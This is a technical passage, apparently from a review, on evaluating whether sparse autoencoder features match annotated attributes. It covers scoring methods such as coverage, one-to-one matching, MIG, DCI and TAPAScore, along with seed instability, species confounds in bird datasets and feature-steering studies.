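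Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, compared SAEs with several older methods. They created 100,000 artificial shoppers, each with two to six of 75 known interests, such as "dog lover", and turned their purchases into vectors. For each interest, they found the feature that ranked shoppers with that interest highest. In 128 dimensions, the average precision among the top-ranked shoppers was 0.75 for ICA and 0.53 for an SAE, even after they merged SAE features that pointed in similar directions. Choosing the best feature for each interest should have favoured the SAE, because it had more features to choose from. Kozaczuk's team point out that they made the interests independent, which is what ICA assumes.

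On vectors from a trained transformer, the SAE did better, recovering the directions of 73 of the 75 interests (97%), compared with 59% for ICA. For recovering a shopper's mix of interests, where a perfect score is 1, the SAE scored 0.58, ICA 0.53 and PCA 0.25. The best possible linear method, which used the true answers, scored 0.78.

The SAE's advantage over ICA was much smaller on purchases by 5,027 real people. A language model read descriptions of the features and chose those relevant to a query, such as "coffee enthusiast", and the team ranked people by the chosen features. Nobody used the labels to choose features, so these scores don't have the usual selection bias. For six shopping interests, the average AUROC was 0.705 for the SAE and 0.695 for ICA. The difference was statistically significant over five training seeds (p = 0.004) but too small to matter for most purposes. For two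 life events, having a child and moving house, the scores were about equal, at 0.715 for the SAE and 0.713 for ICA.

In the neutrino study, PCA found a component similar to the best SAE features. The SAE had separate features for clean events and for events dominated by weakly confirmed light pulses, while PCA combined the two into one component. A linear probe predicted the error in the model's estimate of the neutrino's direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the study's tests for this error. Without the probe, one might have concluded that the model didn't represent this error.

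The study also checked whether matches that were not due to chance could be explained by other differences between events. Its best feature separated bright, clean events from dim, noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.91 on new data. Bright events differ from dim ones in many ways, so the study compared only events with similar pulse counts, total light and directions, and the AUROC fell to 0.79. A second feature's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.84 under the same kind of control, so these controls can also reveal a match that other differences had hidden. For "striped wing", one could compare only photographs with similar backgrounds and birds of similar size.

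### Features that change with the training seed

A match that passes all these checks may still exist in only one SAE, because training starts from random weights and a different random seed can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

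By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features on a small Pythia model shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. On the Pythia model, the overlap fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear in another SAE.

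Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more stability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time, though they compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones fired less than half as often as the stable ones, so matches for rare attributes are again the least secure. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable in SAEs with 64 features active at once, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256.

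Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lie in roughly the same region of activation space in every SAE, so these features are not just noise. They also found that each SAE divides this region differently. If "striped wing" falls in such a region, one SAE might have a single feature for it and another might spread it over three. The best single-feature score would then depend on the seed, while a score for small groups of features might vary less.

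An average over attributes can also stay stable while the underlying features change. In Korznikov's experiments, the probing accuracy of trained SAEs varied between seeds by only about 0.03. None of the three stability studies measured how much the best score for an individual attribute varies.

The neutrino study comes closest, with four seeds. A feature similar to its best one appeared in all four SAEs and passed every test in three of them. Its feature for noisy events passed only in the SAE where the researchers first found it. Anyone claiming that a model has a striped-wing feature should therefore train several SAEs, repeat the search in each and report every score, because picking the best seed would bring back the selection bias that the other checks remove.

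## Reducing a table of scores to one number

A score matrix for CUB can have millions of entries, so researchers who compare many SAEs usually reduce each matrix to one number. They can do this in several ways, which may rank the same SAEs differently.

### Reading by attribute or by feature

Take an SAE with four features, scored by AUROC against three attributes:

| | Striped wing | Red belly | Long bill | Feature's best |
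|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Feature 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Feature 3 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Feature 4 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Attribute's best | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.57 | |

The bottom row shows how well the SAE has found each attribute, and it averages 0.80. The last column shows how well each feature matches any attribute, and it averages only 0.66. If a score above 0.7 counts as a match, two thirds of the attributes have a match, but only a quarter of the features do.

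Which of these matters depends on the use. Features 2 to 4 match nothing, which matters a lot to someone who plans to read through the features one by one but not to someone who wants a detector for striped wings.

Both averages can also improve when the SAE does not. Adding features never lowers the average over attributes, because each attribute keeps its best match. This is why studies subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Deleting features can raise the average over features. If we delete every feature except Feature 1, that average rises from 0.66 to 0.92, while the average over attributes falls only from 0.80 to 0.79.

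### What coverage hides

Coverage is the average over attributes, 0.80 here. Karvonen's team compute it with F1 and Klenitskiy and colleagues with correlation. Feature 1 provides the scores for both striped wings and red bellies, so a coverage of 0.80 doesn't mean that the SAE has a separate feature for each. Feature 1 may respond to a group of species that have both, in which case it would be useless for telling the two attributes apart. An SAE with three separate features, each scoring 0.78 on its own attribute, would have lower coverage, although most people would prefer it.

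In the GPTRec film recommender that Klenitskiy's team studied, the same feature correlates best with both the "Animation" genre (0.60) and the "Children" genre (0.55). Both correlations count fully towards the average over 19 genres.

Klotz and colleagues call their search for the best single feature "one-to-one matching", but they run it separately for each attribute, so one feature can match several attributes. Their groups of features can overlap in the same way.

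### Giving each attribute its own feature

A true one-to-one matching uses each feature at most once and picks the assignment with the highest total score. In the example, the best assignment pairs red belly with Feature 1 (0.90), striped wing with Feature 2 (0.62) and long bill with Feature 3 (0.55), for an average of 0.69. Feature 1 scores higher than Feature 2 on striped wing, but swapping the two features would lower red belly's score by more than it would raise striped wing's. The average is therefore informative, but the individual pairs are a poor guide to naming features.

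With three attributes and four features, there are only 24 assignments to try. For hundreds of attributes and thousands of features, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use it to test SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. They match directions instead of firings, and compute

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|\mathbf{w}_j^{\top}\mathbf{d}_i\right|,$$

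where $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction of SAE feature $j$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the known direction matched with it, and $L$ and $N$ are the numbers of SAE features and known features. MCC stands for "mean correlation coefficient", although the quantity it averages is a cosine similarity.

The benchmark recommends SAEs with 4,096 features, which can match at most a quarter of the known features. Dividing by the smaller of the two counts avoids penalising these SAEs for the rest. This is reasonable when all the SAEs are the same size, but it would reward tiny ones if sizes differed. In the example, an SAE with only Feature 1 would score 0.92 if we divided by one, and 0.31 if we divided by the number of attributes.

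One-to-one matching also fails when features are copies of each other. Four copies of Feature 1 would score 0.79, because each attribute could be matched to its own copy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report *uniqueness*, the number of different best matches divided by the number of SAE features. The original four features have two different best matches, striped wing and long bill, so their uniqueness is 0.5. The four copies would have a uniqueness of 0.25.

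MCC misses another kind of error because it compares only directions. Chanin trained SAEs with different numbers of active features and found that F1 fell once an SAE had more active features than the data required. The extra activations were false alarms, which MCC did not penalize. Annotated attributes have no known directions, so matching them one-to-one with features requires alignment scores such as F1, which do count false alarms.

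One-to-one matching can be too strict when attributes overlap. Many animated films are made for children, so a good SAE may not need separate features for the animation and children's genres. If one feature is the best match for both, one-to-one matching would assign a worse feature to one of them, lowering the score partly because the labels overlap.

### Counting the attributes that have a detector

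Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of *unique detectors*, meaning the number of different labels among the units that pass their IoU cut-off. Ten units that all detect dogs count as one unique detector.

This count penalizes shared features. With a cut-off of 0.7, the example has just one unique detector, because Feature 1 is labeled "striped wing" and can't also count for red belly. Coverage, by contrast, gives Feature 1 full credit for both attributes.

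Wider layers can have more unique detectors because they have more units. Bau's team tested this by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and widening its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. The new network had many more unique detectors, although its classification accuracy was half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few new concepts. Bau's team suggests that the network may have reached its limit for separating concepts, or that recognising scenes may need only a limited number of them.

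A total can also stay about the same while the mix of detectors changes. When Bau and colleagues trained a network without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off during training, it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. They therefore break their counts down by category.

Any count of this kind depends on the cut-off. In the example, all three attributes pass at 0.56, two pass at 0.70, and only one passes at 0.91. A small change in the features can push many scores past the cut-off. A researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing the scores can also choose one that makes the result look better. Reporting the count at several cut-offs makes this harder.

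### The gap between best and second best

Researchers faced the same problem in the late 2010s, when they tried to train networks whose components each represent one factor of an image, such as floor colour or object size. They called this *disentanglement* and usually tested it on computer-generated images for which they knew every factor.

One of their measures is the mutual information gap (MIG), which Ricky Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018. It gives a high score only if one component is clearly more informative about a factor than any other:

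$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\frac{I(z_{(1)};a) - I(z_{(2)};a)}{H(a)}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of factors, $I$ is the mutual information between a component and a factor, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two components with the most information about factor $a$. Dividing by the factor's entropy, $H(a)$, scales the result to between 0 and 1. The SAP score, from the same period, uses a similar gap but scores each component by how well it predicts the factor.

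If we use AUROC instead of mutual information, the gaps in the example are 0.30 for striped wing, 0.32 for red belly and 0.01 for long bill, or 0.21 on average. Adding a copy of Feature 1 reduces the gaps for striped wing and red belly to zero without changing coverage, so the gap penalises redundant features. It doesn't show that Feature 1 matches two attributes, because it compares features on one attribute at a time. The gap along a row does show this, since Feature 1's best two scores differ by only 0.02.

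DCI, by Eastwood and Williams (2018), covers both directions. It trains a model to predict each factor from all the components and records how important each component was for each prediction. *Disentanglement* is high if a component is important for only one factor, *completeness* is high if a factor depends on only one component, and *informativeness* measures how good the predictions are. For disentanglement, each component's importances are divided by their sum to give shares $p_a$, and the score is

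$$D = 1 + \sum_{a=1}^{A} p_a \log_A p_a .$$

A component scores 1 if it is important for only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. As a rough illustration, we can measure importance as the amount by which an AUROC exceeds 0.5. Feature 1's shares of importance are then 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07, and its disentanglement is only 0.19.

These measures can give very different results. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* applies them to images with six varying factors, two of which, floor colour and background colour, are correlated. The table compares the components of a BetaVAE, a network designed for disentanglement, with components that other methods extract from it. DMA, the paper's own method, searches for components that each respond to different pixels.

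| | DCI | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE's own components | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| PCA | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| ICA | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| DMA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

ICA scores higher than the BetaVAE's own components on DCI and MIG, but comes last on SAP. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible cause is the scale of the ICA components, which can affect SAP's classifiers but doesn't affect mutual information.

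The measures are also a poor fit for SAEs. They were designed for a handful of components and a complete list of factors, whereas most of an SAE's thousands of features may match nothing on the list. Measures that use the gap between scores also penalise feature splitting, even when each of the split features is precise.

### Averages over features

Nobody knows the full list of factors for CUB, so the same paper uses a simpler summary. It averages each component over all photographs of a species, then calculates the Spearman rank correlation between the component and each attribute across the 200 species. Each component's score is its correlation with its best-matching attribute, and the summary is the mean score over components.

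The result depends on how many components are included:

| Components included | 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ICA | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| DMA | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Of the six methods compared, PCA scores best with one component and second worst with 30. A method can therefore improve its score by returning only a few strong components. It could also do so by returning 30 versions of "white bird", since the average doesn't require different components to match different attributes. Picking the best of 312 attributes also raises the score. A component unrelated to any of them would average about 0.20 if the attributes were independent of one another.

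*Label purity* takes the $N$ images on which a feature is most active and measures the share that have the most common label among them, averaged over features. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) uses it to evaluate one SAE dictionary trained jointly on several models, so that the same feature can describe CLIP and DINO. On CLIP's image features, purity was 0.80 for the top 10 images and 0.64 for the top 100, compared with 0.60 and 0.49 for USAE, an earlier method with the same aim.

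Purity is precision at the top of the ranking, with the label chosen afterwards. Like precision, it depends on how common the label is. If 40% of the images show a person, a feature that ranks images at random will have an average purity of at least 0.40. Purity also ignores recall, so a feature that fires on just ten photographs of buses gets a perfect score for "bus". Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues warn that the Open Images labels they use are incomplete, and they use purity only to compare the two methods on the same images.

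### Features that never fire

Some SAE features are silent, meaning they never fire on the test images. They can't affect coverage, but they can change an average over features. A silent feature has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its values tie, so adding four to the example would lower the average from 0.66 to 0.58. Their F1 score would count as zero, and their correlation is undefined.

Nasiri-Sarvi et al. leave silent features out of the purity average. This affects the comparison because 15.6% of SPARC's features were silent for each model, while USAE's share was 31.0% for CLIP's image features and 9.3% for DINO. SPARC would still lead if silent features counted as zero, but its lead for the top 10 images would grow from 0.19 to 0.26 on CLIP and shrink from 0.15 to 0.09 on DINO.

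Giving a score of zero to features that never activate isn't always fair, though. A feature for traffic lights may be inactive on CUB simply because the dataset contains only birds, but a feature that is also inactive on the SAE's training data wastes capacity. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, features that wasted capacity in this way seem to explain why Matryoshka SAEs, otherwise the best design, did worse at the lowest numbers of active features. It helps to report how many features never activate on each dataset, and the average score with and without them.

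### Which attributes count, and how much

Coverage is a *macro average*, in which every attribute has the same weight. A *micro average* pools the individual decisions first, so common attributes weigh more. Suppose that 400 photographs show a black eye and 10 show a spotted tail, and that the best features for the two attributes make these errors:

| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
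|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black eye | 360 | 40 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Spotted tail | 2 | 8 | 8 | 0.20 |
| Both pooled | 362 | 48 | 48 | 0.88 |

The macro average is 0.55 and the micro average is 0.88. An SAE could miss every rare attribute and still have an excellent micro average. But a few attributes with hardly any positives, whose scores are the noisiest, can change a macro average a lot.

For the film recommender, the best features have a mean recall of 0.57 when every genre counts equally and 0.53 when genres are weighted by how often they occur. The weighted mean is lower because recall is low for common, broad genres such as drama.

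Coverage and board reconstruction differ in this way too, but Cao and colleagues warn against treating them as two averages of the same scores.

Even a macro average gives a property more weight if several attributes describe it. In CUB, belly colour counts 15 times. Averaging within each of CUB's 28 attribute groups first, and then over the groups, would give every group the same weight.

AUROC is undefined for attributes with no positive examples, and software often records their F1 as zero. Nasiri-Sarvi's team avoid this problem in a separate test of single features by keeping only labels with at least 50 positive images, which leaves 432 of 601. Such a rule is sensible, but the average depends on the minimum chosen, so papers should report that minimum.

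Cao's team found a related problem in the standard code for scoring Othello SAEs. Each of the 64 squares can hold the player's own disc, an opponent's disc or nothing, which makes 192 properties. The code leaves the 64 "empty" properties out of the scoring but still divides by 192, so even a perfect SAE can't get a coverage score above 128/192, or 0.667. Cao and colleagues publish the uncorrected scores to allow comparison with earlier ones. Multiplying them by 1.5 gives the average over the properties that were scored.

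If the same ceiling applies to the SAE scores that Karvonen's team published, their best Othello coverage rises from 0.52 to 0.78. If the random-weight baseline is corrected too, the SAE would close 0.64 of the gap between that baseline and the linear probes, instead of 0.35. Othello would then be ahead of chess, where the SAE closes 0.43 of the gap. The correction may not apply, because the 0.99 they report for linear probes is above the ceiling and must come from a different calculation.

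### Showing the spread

Two SAEs with the same mean can be useful for very different things. In Klenitskiy's results for music, the best feature for each genre has an average correlation of 0.32, but the genres range from 0.14 to 0.90. An SAE that scored 0.32 on every genre would have no feature good enough to control recommendations with confidence, while this one has at least one excellent feature. For films, the mean is 0.44, and only four of the 19 genres exceed 0.5. Two of those four, "Animation" and "Children", share a feature.

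When there are only a few attributes, a report can list the best score for each and the feature that achieved it. In the worked example, "0.92 (Feature 1), 0.90 (Feature 1), 0.57 (Feature 2)" shows that long bill has no good match and that Feature 1 matches both of the other attributes well. For the 312 attributes of CUB, a plot of the best scores in descending order can replace the list, ideally with each attribute's chance level on the same axes.

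Comparisons between SAEs also need scores for each attribute, because a gain of 0.02 in mean coverage could come from a small improvement on most attributes or a large one on a few rare ones. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that their mean correlation fluctuated between training runs, and they averaged five runs for each setting. Listing the difference for each attribute across several runs would show whether the same attributes improve each time.

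## Whether a match shows that the feature carries the attribute

A feature can match an attribute well in every training run without responding to the attribute itself. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 photographs show sparrows, and that 80 of these sparrows and 20 other birds have striped wings. As a detector of striped wings, a feature that fires on every sparrow and nothing else has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.73. A feature that does respond to striped wings, but has 60 true positives and 20 false positives, has an F1 of only 0.67. A search for the feature with the highest F1 would therefore return the sparrow feature, even though it also fires on the 40 sparrows with plain wings. Testing on new photographs or shuffling the labels wouldn't expose the problem, because the relationship between sparrows and striped wings is real.

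Researchers disagree about how much this matters. If an alignment score is supposed to measure how well a feature predicts a label, the sparrow feature deserves its high score. But Klotz and colleagues think a feature that encodes an attribute should also change when only that attribute changes. They give an example from COCO that looks suspicious by this standard. The feature that best matched "sports ball" had its four highest values on photographs of tennis, one of which had no visible ball.

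### How much a bird's species reveals

The problem is hard to avoid in CUB because the kind of bird predicts many of its attributes. According to *DiConStruct* (2024), 73% of warblers have an all-purpose bill, compared with 34% of other birds. A perfect warbler detector would therefore have a precision of 0.73 for "all-purpose bill", although only 39% of all birds in the dataset have one. The effect is weaker for some attributes, such as black eyes, which 92% of warblers and 83% of other birds have.

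*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained to predict attributes recognise one that is unusual for a bird's species. The test used 38,400 generated pictures of 33 CUB species, each picture with one attribute replaced. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, one concept bottleneck model predicted exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. Such models were right about up to 96.7% of attributes on CUB, but they recognised the new attribute in at most 45.7% of cases. The drop from 96.7% exaggerates the problem, because most attributes are absent from any given bird and a model can be right about those by predicting absence, whereas the new attribute is always present. But 45.7% is still poor, given that human annotators scored 94.0%.

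Two checks for this problem need no new images. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) uses a predictor that ignores the photograph and returns the average label for the bird's species. If this predictor scores as high as a feature does, species alone could explain the match. A second check computes AUROC using only pairs of photographs that show the same species. A feature that depends only on species has the same value for both photographs in each pair, so it scores 0.5. This check requires CUB's image labels rather than the species vote. A low score is hard to interpret, though, because image labels within a species often differ only because of pose or annotator error.

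### Scores that rely on the head

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues examined which part of the bird a model's attribute scores depend on. Their main test used a model that scores each attribute on small patches, 33 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, and keeps the highest score, so the position of the highest-scoring patch shows where the evidence came from. CUB includes the positions of 15 body parts, so the team checked whether the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part that the attribute describes. They included only cases in which the part was visible and the model correctly predicted the attribute. The table gives the share of patches within this distance.

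| Part that the attribute describes | Model trained on species labels | Model trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species labels, the model mostly used the head to predict attributes of the belly, wings and tail. The head is the best guide to the species, and the species determines all the labels. Image labels weakened this shortcut, but tails and legs were still badly located. A second test compared attributes that share a description but concern different parts, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. It was closer in 52% of cases with species labels and 57% with image labels, compared with 50% expected by chance.

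Seeing more of the image gives a model more cues to the species. A linear classifier given only the patch model's attribute scores identified the species in 43% of photographs. The figure rose to 72% when a model that could use the whole image replaced the patch model.

They then tested models trained on species labels on images in which the relevant part of each bird was blurred. The patch model's score fell by 0.44 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 when they blurred a random area. The fall was 0.76 when the relevant part was the head and only 0.14 when it was another part. In a concept embedding model, which uses the whole image, the score fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area had about half that effect. The same blurring changed this model's species prediction in 19% of cases, so its predictions did depend on the hidden parts,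 even though its attribute scores barely showed it.

Saralajew's team trained all of these scores with attribute labels, so the results apply to unsupervised features only by analogy. An SAE never receives the labels, and its training doesn't reward a "wing" feature for relying on the head. But searching thousands of features for the best match to a label could have a similar effect. If most red bellies in a collection belong to cardinals, a feature for the cardinal's crest may predict "red belly" better than any feature for bellies, in which case the search will return the crest feature. The team says that unsupervised methods need equally careful auditing.

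### Changing one attribute at a time

Klotz's group tested SAE features by editing one attribute of a photograph and checking whether the matched features responded. They made two collections of paired images with Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs, because SUB doesn't show the same bird before and after the change.

synCUB uses SUB's 33 species and its list of 45 attributes. Flux2 edited a photograph of a bird to add an attribute, such as a spotted breast, using a photograph of another bird with that attribute as a reference. It was instructed to change only that attribute and to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. This produced 3,063 image pairs covering 43 attributes. A classifier trained on CUB misclassified the edited attribute in at least one image in 54% of the pairs, and these were flagged. Members of the research team reviewed the flagged pairs and removed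 130, which left 2,933.

To estimate how many bad edits remained, they rechecked 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs without knowing which were which. They rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs, so they put the remaining error rate at roughly 10%. They also rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs, although the original review had removed only about 8% of those. The original review therefore probably missed some bad edits, and the true error rate may be higher.

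For synCOCO, they only removed objects, since adding one to an everyday scene often looks implausible. In each photograph, they chose the class with the fewest objects and used Flux2 to remove every object in that class. They kept 2,534 of 9,000 edited pairs, covering 79 of COCO's 80 classes, and a person checked every pair they kept. They rejected 36% of the edits that the classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still there.

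They call their measure the *Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score*, or TAPAScore. The features come from the matching search on the original photographs, either the single best feature for each attribute or a group found by Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. Let $g_{\text{add}}$ be 1 if any feature matched to the added attribute fires on an image and 0 otherwise, and let $g_{\text{rem}}$ be the same for the removed attribute. For an original image $\mathbf{x}$ and its edited version $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$,

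$$\delta_{\text{add}} = g_{\text{add}}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - g_{\text{add}}(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = g_{\text{rem}}(\hat{\mathbf{x}}) - g_{\text{rem}}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Averaging each of these over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose an edit changes a bird's belly from solid to striped. The table shows three possible results for the matched features.

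| | "Striped belly" features | "Solid belly" features | $\delta_{\text{add}} - \delta_{\text{rem}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond | Off, then on | On, then off | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| Only "striped belly" responds | Off, then on | On both times | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Neither responds | Off both times | On both times | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If these were the only three pairs, the TAPAScore would be 1. The best possible score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added and the team sets $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ to zero.

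Features can score low even when they track the attribute. For example, a feature that fires on only a fifth of striped bellies, and never on unstriped ones, will usually stay off after the edit, so it scores low. A change in how strongly a feature fires also doesn't affect the score unless the value reaches or leaves zero.

### Where matching and perturbation scores part

The next table shows how the scores change with dictionary size for SAEs on CLIP, using groups of up to three features. The matching scores are those above the level of an untrained SAE.

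| SAE | Matching on CUB | TAPAScore on synCUB | TAPAScore on synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 features | Follows the matching score | Falls in large dictionaries |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Rises until 2,048, but is lower overall |
| TopK | Rises until 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls in large dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | Mostly rises, up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

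On COCO, matching scores rose with dictionary size for all four kinds of SAE and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. The TAPAScore also rose up to that point, then fell for every kind except Matryoshka. With DINOv2 in place of CLIP, the TAPAScore fell less on both datasets, and Matryoshka SAEs did best on synCUB at the largest sizes. So how much a large dictionary lowers the TAPAScore depends partly on the vision model.

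Klotz and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the two scores across SAEs. On synCUB, it was positive for every way of matching features, and highest for Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit with $\beta = 0.5$. On synCOCO, it was near zero for groups and negative for single features. Each correlation has only one point per combination of SAE type and dictionary size, so at most 24 points. The correlations also compare whole SAEs, so even a high one wouldn't show that the best-matched attributes within an SAE are the ones that pass the perturbation test. Showing that would require both scores for each attribute.

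The team concludes that large TopK dictionaries match the labels better without encoding the attributes. This may be because larger dictionaries contain more specific features. A feature for the striped belly of one species can help match "striped belly" on ordinary photographs, but it may stay off when Flux2 gives stripes to another species. If so, the feature responds to stripes, but only in combination with other things, and calling it a "striped belly" feature would still be misleading.

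### Artefacts in the edited images

Another possible reason is that edited images differ from real ones in unintended ways. The classifier that checked the edits had an F1 of 0.58 on real CUB photographs and 0.42 on edited ones, and on COCO its F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.42. Klotz's group attributes these drops to the shift from real to edited images. An SAE feature could fail the perturbation test for the same reason. The classifier may also have relied on species cues, in which case its drop on synCUB would be an example of the problem the test is meant to detect.

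The team also measured how often features matched to *other* attributes switched on or off after an edit. For groups of features, this happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. The team describes these rates as low, and they can't easily inflate the TAPAScore, because random switches in opposite directions cancel out. But if an edit to the belly switches one in five of the groups matched to other attributes, either the edit changed more than the belly or the features aren't selective. One could separate these explanations by having Flux2 redraw photographs without changing any attribute and counting the switches. If an SAE's features switch just as often on these photographs, they are mostly reacting to Flux2's redrawing.

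### Steering as a check

Edited images show what turns a feature on. *Steering* tests how a feature affects the model's output by setting the feature to a high value while the model runs. Klenitskiy's team did this with film genres, and the larger steering studies use language models.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a judge model gives each steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive for steering or for detecting concepts. However, another language model had written the descriptions of these features, so poor descriptions could explain some of the failures.

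In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features from human annotations instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature counts as on for a post if it fires on a large enough share of the tokens. To compare tags of different prevalence, they calculated F1 as if every tag had the same prevalence $\pi_0$:

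$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2t}{2t + \frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,f + (1-t)},$$

where $t$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. They set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which penalises false alarms heavily. A feature that fires on 60% of the posts with a tag and 2% of the others scores only 0.06.

They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each forum, from SAEs with about 131,000 features, and steered Gemma 2 9B with each pair on 20 instructions. In one example, they raised an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking too much. The response received ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. For several forums, the average score was about as high as Wu's published score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but prompting still did better.

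The comparison with LoRA is loose, because Wu's team tested different concepts. Tags are simpler than the machine-written descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with tags. But the chosen features steered better than random ones even when both kept their machine-written descriptions, so easier labels can't be the whole explanation. The method didn't work on Llama 3.1 8B. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the best matches from a huge dictionary, so we can infer little from their results about features with middling scores.

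They had also filtered the features by an *output score*, which measures whether raising a feature makes the model produce the words associated with it. They were surprised that removing this filter made only a modest difference, since the features were then no longer selected for their effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) had found that features with high output scores steer much better. Features with high *input scores*, whose associated words match the text that activates them, were relatively ineffective. Alignment scores, like input scores, measure only what activates a feature. The two results could both hold if very precise topic features are active when the model writes about a topic as well as when it reads about it.

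*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing features by statistical association alone is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions resemble a linear probe's often steered about as well as the top-scoring ones. The study links this to feature splitting, so a search for the single best match may miss others that are just as useful for steering.

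Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 whole SAEs, which they trained on three language models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a judge model describe each feature and then predict which texts would activate it, so this score doesn't depend on human labels. They measured steering with AxBench. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active features, and was −0.22 in those with about 520.

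Wang's team then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 out of 2. The improvement barely correlated with interpretability (−0.07), and the team concludes that interpretability is irrelevant for the features that steer best. That conclusion goes too far, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original score. An SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be near zero even if interpretable SAEs still steered better after the selection.

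If steering with a feature fails, the match may still be right, since a model may recognise a topic with one feature and write about it with others. Successful steering is more informative, because a feature that merely occurs alongside baseball shouldn't make the model write about baseball. But steering often pushes features far beyond their usual values, and Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe it as "*controlled* damage".

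### When prediction is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a feature predicts an attribute. Someone who wants to find most of the striped wings in a large archive of similar photographs might well prefer the sparrow feature. In the example, each feature makes 60 errors, but the sparrow feature finds 80 of the 100 striped wings and the striped-wing feature finds 60. Saralajew's team don't treat every gain from such shortcuts as a defect, but they want researchers to identify the source of a gain before crediting it to the attribute.

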